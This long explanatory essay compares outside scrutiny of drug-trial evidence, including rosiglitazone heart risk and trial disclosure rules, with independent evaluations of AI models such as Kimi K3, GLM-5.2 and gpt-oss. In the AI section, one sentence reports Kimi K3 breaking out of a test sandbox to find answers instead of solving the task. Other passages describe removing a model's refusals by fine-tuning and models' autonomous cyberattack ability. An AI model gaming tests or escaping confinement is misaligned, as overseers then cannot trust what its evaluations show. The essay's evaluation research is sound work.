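In July 2007 an FDA advisory board voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to a higher heart risk from rosiglitazone, according to *Thiazolidinediones*. The drug received a boxed warning that year. European regulators suspended it in 2010, and the FDA restricted access soon afterwards.

### Objections about rare events

The trials were a weak basis for measuring heart attacks. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* emphasises that none of them was designed to assess cardiovascular events. Event counts were often tiny. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, presented to the FDA in 2010, of which 15 had no major cardiovascular events and another 21 had events in only one treatment group.

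These zeros make the choice of statistical method important. In a trial with 200 patients in each group, suppose that one patient on rosiglitazone has a heart attack and nobody in the comparison group does. The odds in the comparison group are zero, and the odds ratio would require dividing by zero. A common correction adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, those with and without a heart attack in each group:

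(1.5 ÷ 199.5) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 200.5) ≈ 3.0

Adding half-patients to the counts turns one heart attack into a threefold increase in the odds. The same correction gives a trial with no heart attacks in either group an odds ratio of 1 if the groups are equal in size, so including many such trials pulls the combined estimate towards no effect. Nissen and Wolski used Peto's method, which needs no correction when one group has no events and ignores trials with no events at all. But it is less reliable when the groups differ greatly in size, as they did in many rosiglitazone trials.

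Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) warned in *Rosiglitazone* that results based on so few events can vary substantially with such choices. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* cites a reanalysis with different corrections in which the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant. The estimates still tended to show a higher risk, so the objections made the 2007 result less certain but did not refute it.

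Patients who left the trials early may also have distorted the comparison. In 66% of the 54 trials, the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group than in the rosiglitazone group. Doctors may therefore have observed the rosiglitazone patients for longer and had more time to record heart attacks. Correcting for this requires the date each patient left or fell ill, which summary tables rarely provide.

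A longer trial called RECORD had more reassuring results. It randomly assigned 4,447 patients to rosiglitazone or standard diabetes drugs, both on top of existing treatment, and followed them for an average of 5.5 years. Hospital admissions and deaths from cardiovascular causes were almost equally common in the two groups (hazard ratio 0.99), but there were too few heart attacks to tell whether rosiglitazone raised the risk of having one (hazard ratio 1.14, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.63). At the FDA's request, experts at Duke University re-evaluated the data and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. The FDA lifted its restrictions in 2013, although other researchers had widely criticised RECORD's design and conduct.

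### The 2020 analysis of patient records

Wallach and colleagues later obtained individual participant data for 33 rosiglitazone trials with 21,156 patients, through a data-sharing platform that GSK created. They searched the lists of adverse events for heart attacks, heart failure and deaths. Earlier analyses had used GSK's summaries of 29 of these trials. In 26 of those 29 trials, the patient data contained more heart attacks than the summaries, and in five they contained fewer cardiovascular deaths.

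The team also added summary results from 103 trials for which it had no patient data. Its estimates for heart attacks depended on both the data and the statistical method. A random-effects model, unlike Peto's method, allows the drug's true effect to differ between trials.

| Odds ratio for heart attack (95% confidence interval) | Peto's method | Random-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007, summaries | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | – |
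| Wallach and colleagues, patient records | 1.30 (1.02 to 1.67) | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
| Wallach and colleagues, patient records and summaries | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) |

All of these estimates are above 1, but most of the newer intervals include 1, which would mean no effect. Rosiglitazone may raise the risk of heart attack, probably by less than the 43% reported in 2007. Wallach and colleagues suggest that adding the summary-only trials lowered their estimates because those trials were generally small and had a high or unclear risk of bias, and because researchers may have recruited healthier patients after the 2007 warning.

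The evidence was clearer for heart failure, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (interval 1.14 to 2.09). The team could study heart failure only in the trials with patient data, because the other sources reported it too poorly. But the FDA had already warned about heart failure in 2001 and 2006, so the patient records strengthened a known finding.

The extra heart attacks in the patient records made little difference to the estimated risk. For trials with both kinds of data, Wallach and colleagues got broadly consistent odds ratios from the summaries and the patient records. The summaries had probably undercounted heart attacks to a similar degree in both groups, which would leave the ratio almost unchanged. Wallach and colleagues concluded that patient data might be necessary to classify all adverse events accurately. Their results support that conclusion for counting heart attacks, but much less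 for comparing the risks of the treatments.

Even the patient data had limits. Half of the 33 trials lasted 24 weeks or less, too short to show a risk that develops over years. The team also relied on the terms GSK had used to code each event and did not read case report forms, so it could have missed a heart attack recorded under a term that didn't suggest one. It did not use the dates in the records to analyse when events occurred, partly because it could not have combined the results with those from trials that had only summary data.

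Summaries gave outsiders enough evidence to warn about rosiglitazone, and without them they might have waited years for patient data. But only individual patient records could show how the company had classified each event. Reclassifying the events greatly widened the gap between paroxetine and placebo in Study 329, while correcting the heart-attack counts for rosiglitazone barely changed the odds ratio, a difference nobody could have predicted from the summary tables.

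## Disclosure rules for drug trials and how well they worked

The outside reviewers of Tamiflu, paroxetine and rosiglitazone relied on public pressure, a fraud settlement and long negotiations with companies to get information. Since 2007, legislators, regulators and the drug industry have adopted rules to make disclosure routine. These rules can be judged by whether sponsors supplied the information, whether outsiders could use it, and whether anyone found an error with it. The last test somewhat underrates a rule that deters misreporting, because there will be fewer errors to find.

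### The American registry law

Under the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, the sponsor of a covered trial must post summary results on the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within one year after the last participant's final measurement for the main outcome. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that each trial has one "responsible party", usually the sponsor. The law does not cover observational studies or phase 1 trials, which are small early tests of a drug's safety.

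For ten years people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A detailed federal rule settled most of those questions in January 2017, and the first trials under it came due a year later. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the entire registry in September 2019 for *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. Of the registry's 316,342 trials, 4,209 were due to report under the rule. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these, and on time or late for 63.8%.

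Experienced sponsors reported results on time much more often than the rest. After adjustment for other features of the trials, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. US government agencies met the deadline in only 31.4% of their trials, the worst rate of any group.

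Later counts suggest some improvement. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cites estimates from early 2021, and FDA (2026) published a figure from an internal analysis. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs an independent public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* The campaign group TranspariMED gave the tracker's 2026 figure in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026).

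| American trials due to report | Results posted on time | Results posted at all |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, DeVito and colleagues | 41% | 64% |
| 2021, Ramachandran and colleagues | about 40% | under 70% |
| 2026, FDA | – | 70.4% |
| 2026, Bennett Institute tracker | – | 78.5% |

The counts do not all cover the same trials, so the trend is rough. The two figures for 2026, for example, differ by about eight points. TranspariMED blames the way Congress wrote the law, because the FDA has to search a trial's files to determine whether the duty applies. In February 2020 a federal court also extended the duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

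Posted results are fairly easy to use. Sponsors fill in standard tables, and registry staff review the entries before publication. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research in which registry entries were often more complete than journal articles, though they did not assess quality themselves.

*Reporting Discrepancies Between the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database and Peer-Reviewed Publications* (Hartung et al., 2014) compared the registry and journal results of 110 trials. The value of the main outcome differed in 22 trials. The number of people with a serious adverse event differed in 38, and the registry had the higher number in 33 of those. A mismatch does not establish which version is right, but if the registry's numbers are correct, most of those 38 journal articles underreported serious harms.

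The law may also have changed what companies publish in journals. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared 101 earlier trials of neuropsychiatric drugs, which the law did not cover, with 41 later ones, which it did. Sponsors posted results for 10 of the earlier trials and all of the later ones. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 were never published and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. Only 6 later trials lacked a positive result, and all were published in journals, one with a misleading interpretation. That is a very small sample, and lawsuits and stricter journal policies were also pushing companies to report more fully during those years. The study included only trials supporting drugs that the FDA approved, so it could not show what happens to trials of failed drugs.

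### Enforcement by letter

The maximum fine had reached $14,724 per study per day when *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* appeared. At that rate, a sponsor one year late with a single trial could owe more than $5 million. TranspariMED reports that the FDA had not fined anyone by November 2026.

When trial results seem to be missing, the FDA first sends the sponsor a preliminary notice. If the sponsor doesn't act, the agency can send a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to fix the problem before fines become possible. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones from 2013 to April 2026. The fines column in the agency's public list of formal notices, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, is empty.

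These letters seem to work. Ramachandran and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain every preliminary notice sent up to April 2021, of which 57 concerned missing results. By August 2021, more than 90% of the recipients had posted the results, typically about three weeks after the letter. All three sponsors who had received a formal notice by then reported within a month. The study had no comparison group, but coincidence is unlikely to explain why so many overdue sponsors reported within weeks of a letter.

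The FDA has sent very few preliminary notices, fewer than 250 in thirteen years. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned it to send at least 250 a year and to fine sponsors who ignored a formal notice, according to the agency's reply (FDA 2024). The FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices, but Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* notes that the agency refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion.

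On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried a cheaper method, sending automated messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. TranspariMED, which had suggested the idea, expects hundreds of missing results to appear. Christopher Morten, one of the lawyers behind the petition, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". The FDA has also continued to send individual letters. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency wrote to two biotech companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. The letter to Duchesnay concerns a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

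The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, could also withhold grants from sponsors who do not report. Ramachandran and colleagues found that it had historically not done so on its own. Government auditors criticised the NIH in 2022 for failing to ensure that its trials complied. It has since promised more communication and, if necessary, enforcement.

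### Europe's new registry

Since 2022 an EU regulation has required sponsors to post a summary of results in the CTIS registry within a year of a trial's end. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a check of the first 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and had published no substantive results for the other 98.

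Some sponsors uploaded a document without reporting their results. CTIS accepts results as PDF files, and Bruckner's team found 47 supposed results documents that omitted a main outcome, the number of participants, or both. In a few cases, the team could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. The EMA plans to require a structured numerical format but has not given a date. Other CTIS documents are hard to use because sponsors blacked out whole pages, as Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* describes.

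National regulators can punish sponsors, but they had imposed no sanctions over missing CTIS results when Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight* appeared in 2026. In a letter to health groups that July, EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network to letter* (2026), the regulators promised direct email reminders, monitoring by country, and public counts of trials with results by the end of the year. They did not promise a public list of sponsors that had failed to report.

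### Study reports published by regulators

Much of what the Tamiflu reviewers discovered was in the clinical study reports. In 2014 the EMA adopted Policy 0070, a policy of publishing these reports for new medicines. *Policy 0070 relaunch* (Quigley, 2023) says it applied to applications from 1 January 2015. The first reports, on a gout drug and a cancer drug, appeared in October 2016. Anyone could read them after registering on the agency's website.

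In December 2018 the EMA suspended publication of clinical data because it was preparing to leave London over Brexit and had cut back on work it considered less urgent. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines from October 2020. Publication resumed for medicines with new active substances that received the agency's scientific opinion from September 2023 onwards, and EMA's *Clinical data publication* dates the first new packages to January 2024. A second stage widened the scope. *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2*, from the software company Instem, dates this stage to May 2025. The plans in Quigley (2024), *Clinical data publication*, covered all new applications, including refused and withdrawn ones, and major new uses of existing drugs, but left out generics and biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs).

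The EMA has no plan to collect reports for medicines it authorised during the suspension, according to the consultancy ProductLife Group. The public collection therefore has a gap of nearly five years, except for COVID-19 medicines. Researchers can still request individual reports from that period, just as the Tamiflu reviewers requested theirs.

Canada adopted a similar policy after losing a lawsuit. Peter Doshi, of the Tamiflu team, had asked Health Canada for unpublished reports on Tamiflu, Relenza and human papillomavirus vaccines. The department insisted on a confidentiality agreement, much as Roche had in 2009. In 2018 a federal court ruled that demand unreasonable. New regulations followed in March 2019. Under them, most clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has decided on the drug. The department publishes reports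 for new drugs and accepts requests for older ones.

The FDA has no equivalent policy. According to *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* (Modi, Kichenadasse and colleagues, 2023), the agency encourages companies to publish the reports voluntarily because of the work it would have to do to publish them itself.

Outside reviewers can use study reports from regulators, given enough time and patience. There is less evidence that routine publication of these reports has uncovered errors. The best-known corrections, including those to the published evidence on Tamiflu and Study 329, used reports that outsiders had obtained before routine publication began in October 2016. Routine publication does save reviewers the years of correspondence it could take to obtain the reports.

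### Patient data on request

No American or EU rule required companies to share individual participant data when Modi and colleagues reviewed the subject. In 2013, through the trade associations PhRMA in America and EFPIA in Europe, companies voluntarily pledged to share participant data and protocols with qualified researchers for medicines approved in the United States and the EU. They promised to publish only a synopsis of each clinical study report and to consider requests for the full text.

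Researchers usually request trial data through a platform. Yale University's YODA project handles data from trials by Johnson & Johnson and others, and Vivli, a non-profit platform that opened in 2018, holds data from many companies and universities. Applicants submit a hypothesis and an analysis plan, and disclose their qualifications and conflicts of interest. If reviewers approve the request, the applicants often work in a secure online environment that doesn't let them download the data.

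YODA's first project examined a bone-growth protein used in spinal surgery. The device maker Medtronic provided the data in 2011, and two independent teams analysed them. One team, Fu and colleagues (2013), found that the protein had no proven clinical advantage over an ordinary bone graft and concluded that early journal articles had misrepresented both its benefits and its harms.

Researchers can get trial data through a sharing platform only if the company makes the data eligible. Modi and colleagues examined 304 trials that supported the FDA's approval of 115 cancer drugs over ten years, and found that researchers could request participant data from 45% of them. In a later audit of 316 trials of top-selling medicines, the figure was 64%. The two samples contain different drugs, so the increase does not prove that companies became more open.

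Trial data for some of the most widely used drugs were among the least accessible. Modi and colleagues report that 90% of the trials summarised on the labels of nivolumab, pembrolizumab and pomalidomide, three of the ten best-selling cancer drugs, were ineligible for data sharing. Companies often excluded a trial because they were still following its patients, were waiting for approval in both the United States and Europe, or had consent forms that did not clearly allow sharing. Modi and colleagues argue that continuing follow-up is a poor reason to withhold results that a regulator has already relied on. They're right, since doctors are prescribing the drug based on those results.

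Journals have tried to make data sharing a condition of publication. In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, Naudet and colleagues (2018) asked for the data from 37 trials in The BMJ and PLOS Medicine, which both required sharing. They obtained usable data for 17 trials (46%) and fully reproduced the main results of 14. Two of the other three contained errors that left the conclusions much the same, and the third did not describe its methods well enough for the analysis to be repeated. Researchers who shared their data may have been more careful than those who didn't, so the rate of 14 out of 17 is probably too high for all 37 trials.

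### The companies' objections

Drug companies have argued that study reports contain trade secrets, because a rival could learn from them how to design a trial or write an application, and might use them to win approval in a country with weak data protection. The EU's courts considered this argument after the EMA decided in 2015 to release a report on Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, to another pharmaceutical company. Translarna's maker, PTC Therapeutics, claimed that the whole report was confidential. The General Court rejected the claim in 2018, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in January 2020, along with a similar one against MSD Animal Health.

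The judges decided that there is no general presumption that such reports are confidential. A company has to identify particular passages and explain how their release would harm it. These cases concerned individual requests under the EU's law on access to documents, but the reasoning also makes blanket objections to Policy 0070 hard to sustain. In the policy's first year, the EMA accepted about a quarter of companies' proposed commercial redactions, and such redactions affected only about 0.01% of the 1.3 million pages published. Real trade secrets therefore seem to take up very little of a study report. The litigation still kept the Translarna report private for more than four years.

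Patient privacy is a better reason for caution. Someone with a rare disease may be recognisable from their age, country and date of hospital admission, even with the name removed. Companies and regulators therefore redact details or restrict who can see the data, and both make errors harder to find. Modi and colleagues warn that some anonymisation removes survival times and adverse events, which are often what a reviewer needs most. Secure platforms preserve more detail but can be slow to use, as the Study 329 team found. Little is known about how often anyone would try to identify trial participants, so it is hard to say how much redaction the risk justifies.

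Companies also fear that outsiders will analyse the data badly and frighten patients away from good drugs. *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim and colleagues, 2014) found only 37 published reanalyses, 13 of which reached a different conclusion about which patients to treat. That proportion may be high partly because researchers are more likely to publish a reanalysis that changes something. Entirely independent teams carried out only five of the 37, so most of the different conclusions came from people connected with the original work.

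A changed conclusion may be an improvement. The Tamiflu dispute suggests that competent teams can disagree for years over which patients and outcomes to count. A platform's reviewers cannot prevent such disagreements by vetting applicants, but they can require an analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder for either side to choose a method after seeing its results.

### Which features made a difference

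There is fairly good evidence that a fixed deadline helps. DeVito and colleagues tracked how long sponsors took to post results and found that reporting rose steeply just before the one-year limit, especially among companies. Company trials that missed the limit were more likely than others to stay unreported, so the deadline had much less effect once it had passed.

Reminders can get some of those late sponsors to report their results. Regulators in six European countries had also begun asking sponsors for missing results, and RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that TranspariMED called their efforts "remarkably successful". TranspariMED campaigns for such reminders, so the figures on the American letters are stronger evidence. A regulator has to know whom to remind, which is a practical reason to name one responsible party per trial, though nobody seems to have compared otherwise similar rules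 with and without a named party.

A disclosure rule also has to cover the trials that matter. In October 2020, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 completed trials without results in the American registry, and counted only four as breaches of American law. The count of breaches left out older trials that the 2020 court ruling had just brought under the law, but the universities probably broke no law by leaving most of the results unreported.

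The case for a standard format is based on comparing the two registries. ClinicalTrials.gov requires sponsors to fill in tables, which staff review, whereas CTIS accepted PDFs without basic results. Sponsors could still enter nonsense in required tables if staff didn't review them, and nobody has separated the effect of the tables from the effect of the review. The registries also differ in other ways.

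The evidence that public lists of defaulters improve reporting is weaker. Since 2018, the Oxford tracker has let journalists and campaigners see who has failed to report American trials, but the share of trials reported on time stayed flat from July 2018 to September 2019, while the tracker was online. Naming sponsors may work better when a regulator does it, but the FDA's practice of publishing preliminary notices is too recent to have produced much evidence.

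Fines for breaking disclosure rules are almost untested. The FDA has never imposed one, so any effect so far has come from the threat. Fagan, in *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data*, argues that penalties work tolerably well for large commercial trials "when used" but fail for small academic ones, whose investigators may have no money left once a grant ends. French figures are consistent with this argument. For trials completed in 2021, registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials and 21% of public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). Fagan proposes paying small sponsors part of the cost of reporting.

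Regulators also need money. Ramachandran and colleagues point out that the 2007 law gave the FDA and the NIH new duties without new funds, and the EMA stopped publishing study reports when it was short of staff. Modi and colleagues suggest that companies post the reports for download themselves. They also suggest that independent panels judge requests for patient data, and that companies publish lists of the trials they consider ineligible, with the reasons and the date when each will become available.

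## Kimi K3 and gpt-oss: checking what a model can do

Anyone who doubts a claim about an AI model's abilities can run a new test, which the reviewers of Tamiflu and Study 329 could not do. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 and published their results a week after its launch in July 2026. Their tests did not require Moonshot's training data.

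### The joint test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests of how well K3 can carry out cyberattacks. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then tries to write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the score is the percentage of available milestones that the model reached. There are 16 kinds of milestone, ranging from reaching the flawed code to running the attacker's own code.

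K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The institutes did not name the US models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.AI released in June, scored 24.4%. K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running arbitrary code on the target, while the US models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

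The second test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave K3 initial access to the network and let it work alone until it had used 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Over ten runs, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one run.

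The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. Many real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also deliberately left a route to the end.

TechInformed confirms that this first test took place before the weights were released. The institutes had to use a hosted copy of K3, and the hosting setup let them run only some of their tests. They based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. They reported no attempt to fine-tune K3. A paying customer with the same test materials could have tested a closed model in the same way.

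Access to the weights gave CAISI more control over its evaluation of GLM-5.2 earlier that month. CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so neither Z.AI nor a hosting company could alter the model or add filters. To check that it had set the model up correctly, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores. Other laboratories with the necessary hardware can download the same weights and repeat the work.

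### How the setup changes the score

A model's score depends partly on how hard the tester tried to bring out its ability. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a short prompt from Z.AI that only told the model how to lay out its explanation, answer and confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. A tester who didn't know about it would have underestimated the model without making any obvious mistake.

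Even two government reports from the same month can be hard to compare. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report, three points lower than in the joint report. The best US model in CAISI's report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, scored 57.2%, far below the 76.2% average in the joint report. The joint evaluation may have included newer US models, used different settings, or both. Since it did not name the models, readers cannot tell how much each difference contributed.

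Refusals can also make a model look less able than it is. The institutes switched off the external safeguards around the US models for this reason, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably do not explain K3's low scores. Refusals matter more in biology, where developers train models to decline many questions. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) note that developers of open-weight models usually test only the safety-trained version before release. They compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference in usable dangerous ability grew with model size.

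AISI acknowledges a similar weakness in its own work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, with older closed models. AISI said its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tried to optimise their performance. It also could not tell why a model stalled partway through The Last Ones. The model might have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. Losing track may be easier for an attacker to fix, for example with better software for keeping notes and plans.

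### Leaked questions and private tests

Unlike weak elicitation, which makes scores too low, leaked test questions make them too high. Most benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the text that AI developers collect from the internet. ExploitBench is at risk because it is public and uses flaws that software developers have already patched. Leaks could only have raised K3's score, so they can't mean that K3 is better at hacking than its score suggests. But if the US models had seen more of the leaked material than K3 had, the gap between them would look larger than it is.

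An auditor with the training data could search it for the test questions. This would catch exact copies more reliably than paraphrases or translations, and the auditor would also need the practice tasks from post-training. Testers without the data can write new questions. Open weights help because a downloaded model does not change, whereas the developer of a closed model could update it at any time. Questions written after the download cannot have been in the downloaded model's training data.

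New questions are less useful if the model can look up the answers during the test. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reported in August that K3 had found the answers to a cybersecurity test instead of solving it. The training data would not have revealed this, so a reader who wants to rule it out needs the test transcripts.

Keeping test questions private is the other common defence against leaks. CAISI (2026) used some private questions when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek's published scores suggested that the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran nine benchmarks and judged the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Five of the nine benchmarks show the disagreement.

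| Test | Are the questions public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics contest) | Yes | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 63% | 46% |

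DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by 5 points on the public software test and by 16 on the private one. Training on some of the public questions could explain the difference, but the model also trailed by 14 points on the public hacking puzzles, so it may have been worse at some kinds of difficult work. The mathematics contest was too easy to separate the models. CAISI did not accuse DeepSeek of training on test questions, and these figures would not prove that it did.

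DeepSeek had also chosen which benchmarks to report. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not pick them by their results. A protocol provides the same safeguard in a drug trial, and Study 329 shows what can happen when a company departs from its protocol.

Outsiders cannot check private tests. CAISI had not published PortBench's questions, and in May it only promised a detailed description. Readers cannot tell whether some tasks were faulty, whether the marking was fair, or whether the programs happened to suit American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones. CAISI also relied on PortBench when it disputed Z.AI's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. GLM-5.2 had done significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. In both cases, CAISI was asking readers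 to give a private test more weight than public ones.

A second tester with different questions can partly solve this problem. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6. AISI gave GLM-5.2 its own set of 70 short hacking tasks and also found it comparable to Opus 4.6, at all four levels of difficulty. On longer simulated attacks, AISI found it closer to the older Opus 4.5. The two institutes work together and could miss some of the same problems, but a faulty question in one set is unlikely to skew the other set's results in the same way. Nobody has corroborated the PortBench results in this way. CAISI could also publish its questions after retiring them, so that others could check the marking without compromising a test still in use.

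### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The K3 test measured how the model behaved as released. In August 2025, OpenAI made a harder claim about gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models. It said that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach the "High" threshold in the company's safety rules for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. OpenAI also said that the model stayed below that threshold for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks even after hostile fine-tuning. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

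The evidence comes from Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers, all OpenAI employees, took the role of an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The team first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist tasks, including finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers or outside testers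 could match.

In one of the biology tests, the released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the hostile training, it scored higher than human experts. The zero accurately reflected how the model behaves as shipped, but it was almost no evidence of what the model can do.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on four further tests that the team ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. The team had trained it specifically to find errors in laboratory procedures, but it still could not match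 human experts at this.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with open-weight models that an attacker could already download, namely DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but often by a small margin. In most of the biology tests, at least one of the other models was already about as good as the released gpt-oss without its browser. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing danger.

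OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, and it says that this underestimates what those models could do in the worst case. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so it does not weaken OpenAI's conclusion. The comparison with o3 is the weaker part of the argument, because it can show that gpt-oss was below "High" only if o3 was, and OpenAI itself judged that o3 was.

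### What METR could review

METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release without testing gpt-oss itself. It had an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the data and tasks OpenAI used for the hostile fine-tuning, and transcripts from tests of a different model, o4-mini, after similar training.

METR needed the attack's training data much more than the text gpt-oss had originally learned from, because reviewers can't tell whether a fine-tuning attack was a serious attempt unless they know what the attackers trained the model on. For instance, METR recommended that OpenAI train the model on material more like ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI added such material.

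METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight, apparently because METR considered one of the nine only partly addressed. In that recommendation, METR had asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement from test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

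This gap matters because o3 had already beaten human experts on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so METR thought it might largely decide whether a model counted as "High". Outsiders can download gpt-oss, train it further and perhaps get better scores than OpenAI did, but without the threshold they can't tell whether those scores would refute OpenAI's claim. The original training data would not help, because the threshold is a decision rule. OpenAI could have published it with little downside and without revealing any training method.

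The terms of the review also limited METR. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The agreement was still much less strict than the one Roche had offered the Tamiflu reviewers, and it let METR publish its main complaint.

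### What newer open-weight models changed

OpenAI found that gpt-oss barely improved on other open-weight models, but it was comparing gpt-oss with the models of mid-2025, and stronger open-weight models soon followed. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released in December 2025. K3 then outperformed GLM-5.2 on both of the joint cyber tests. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models of 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

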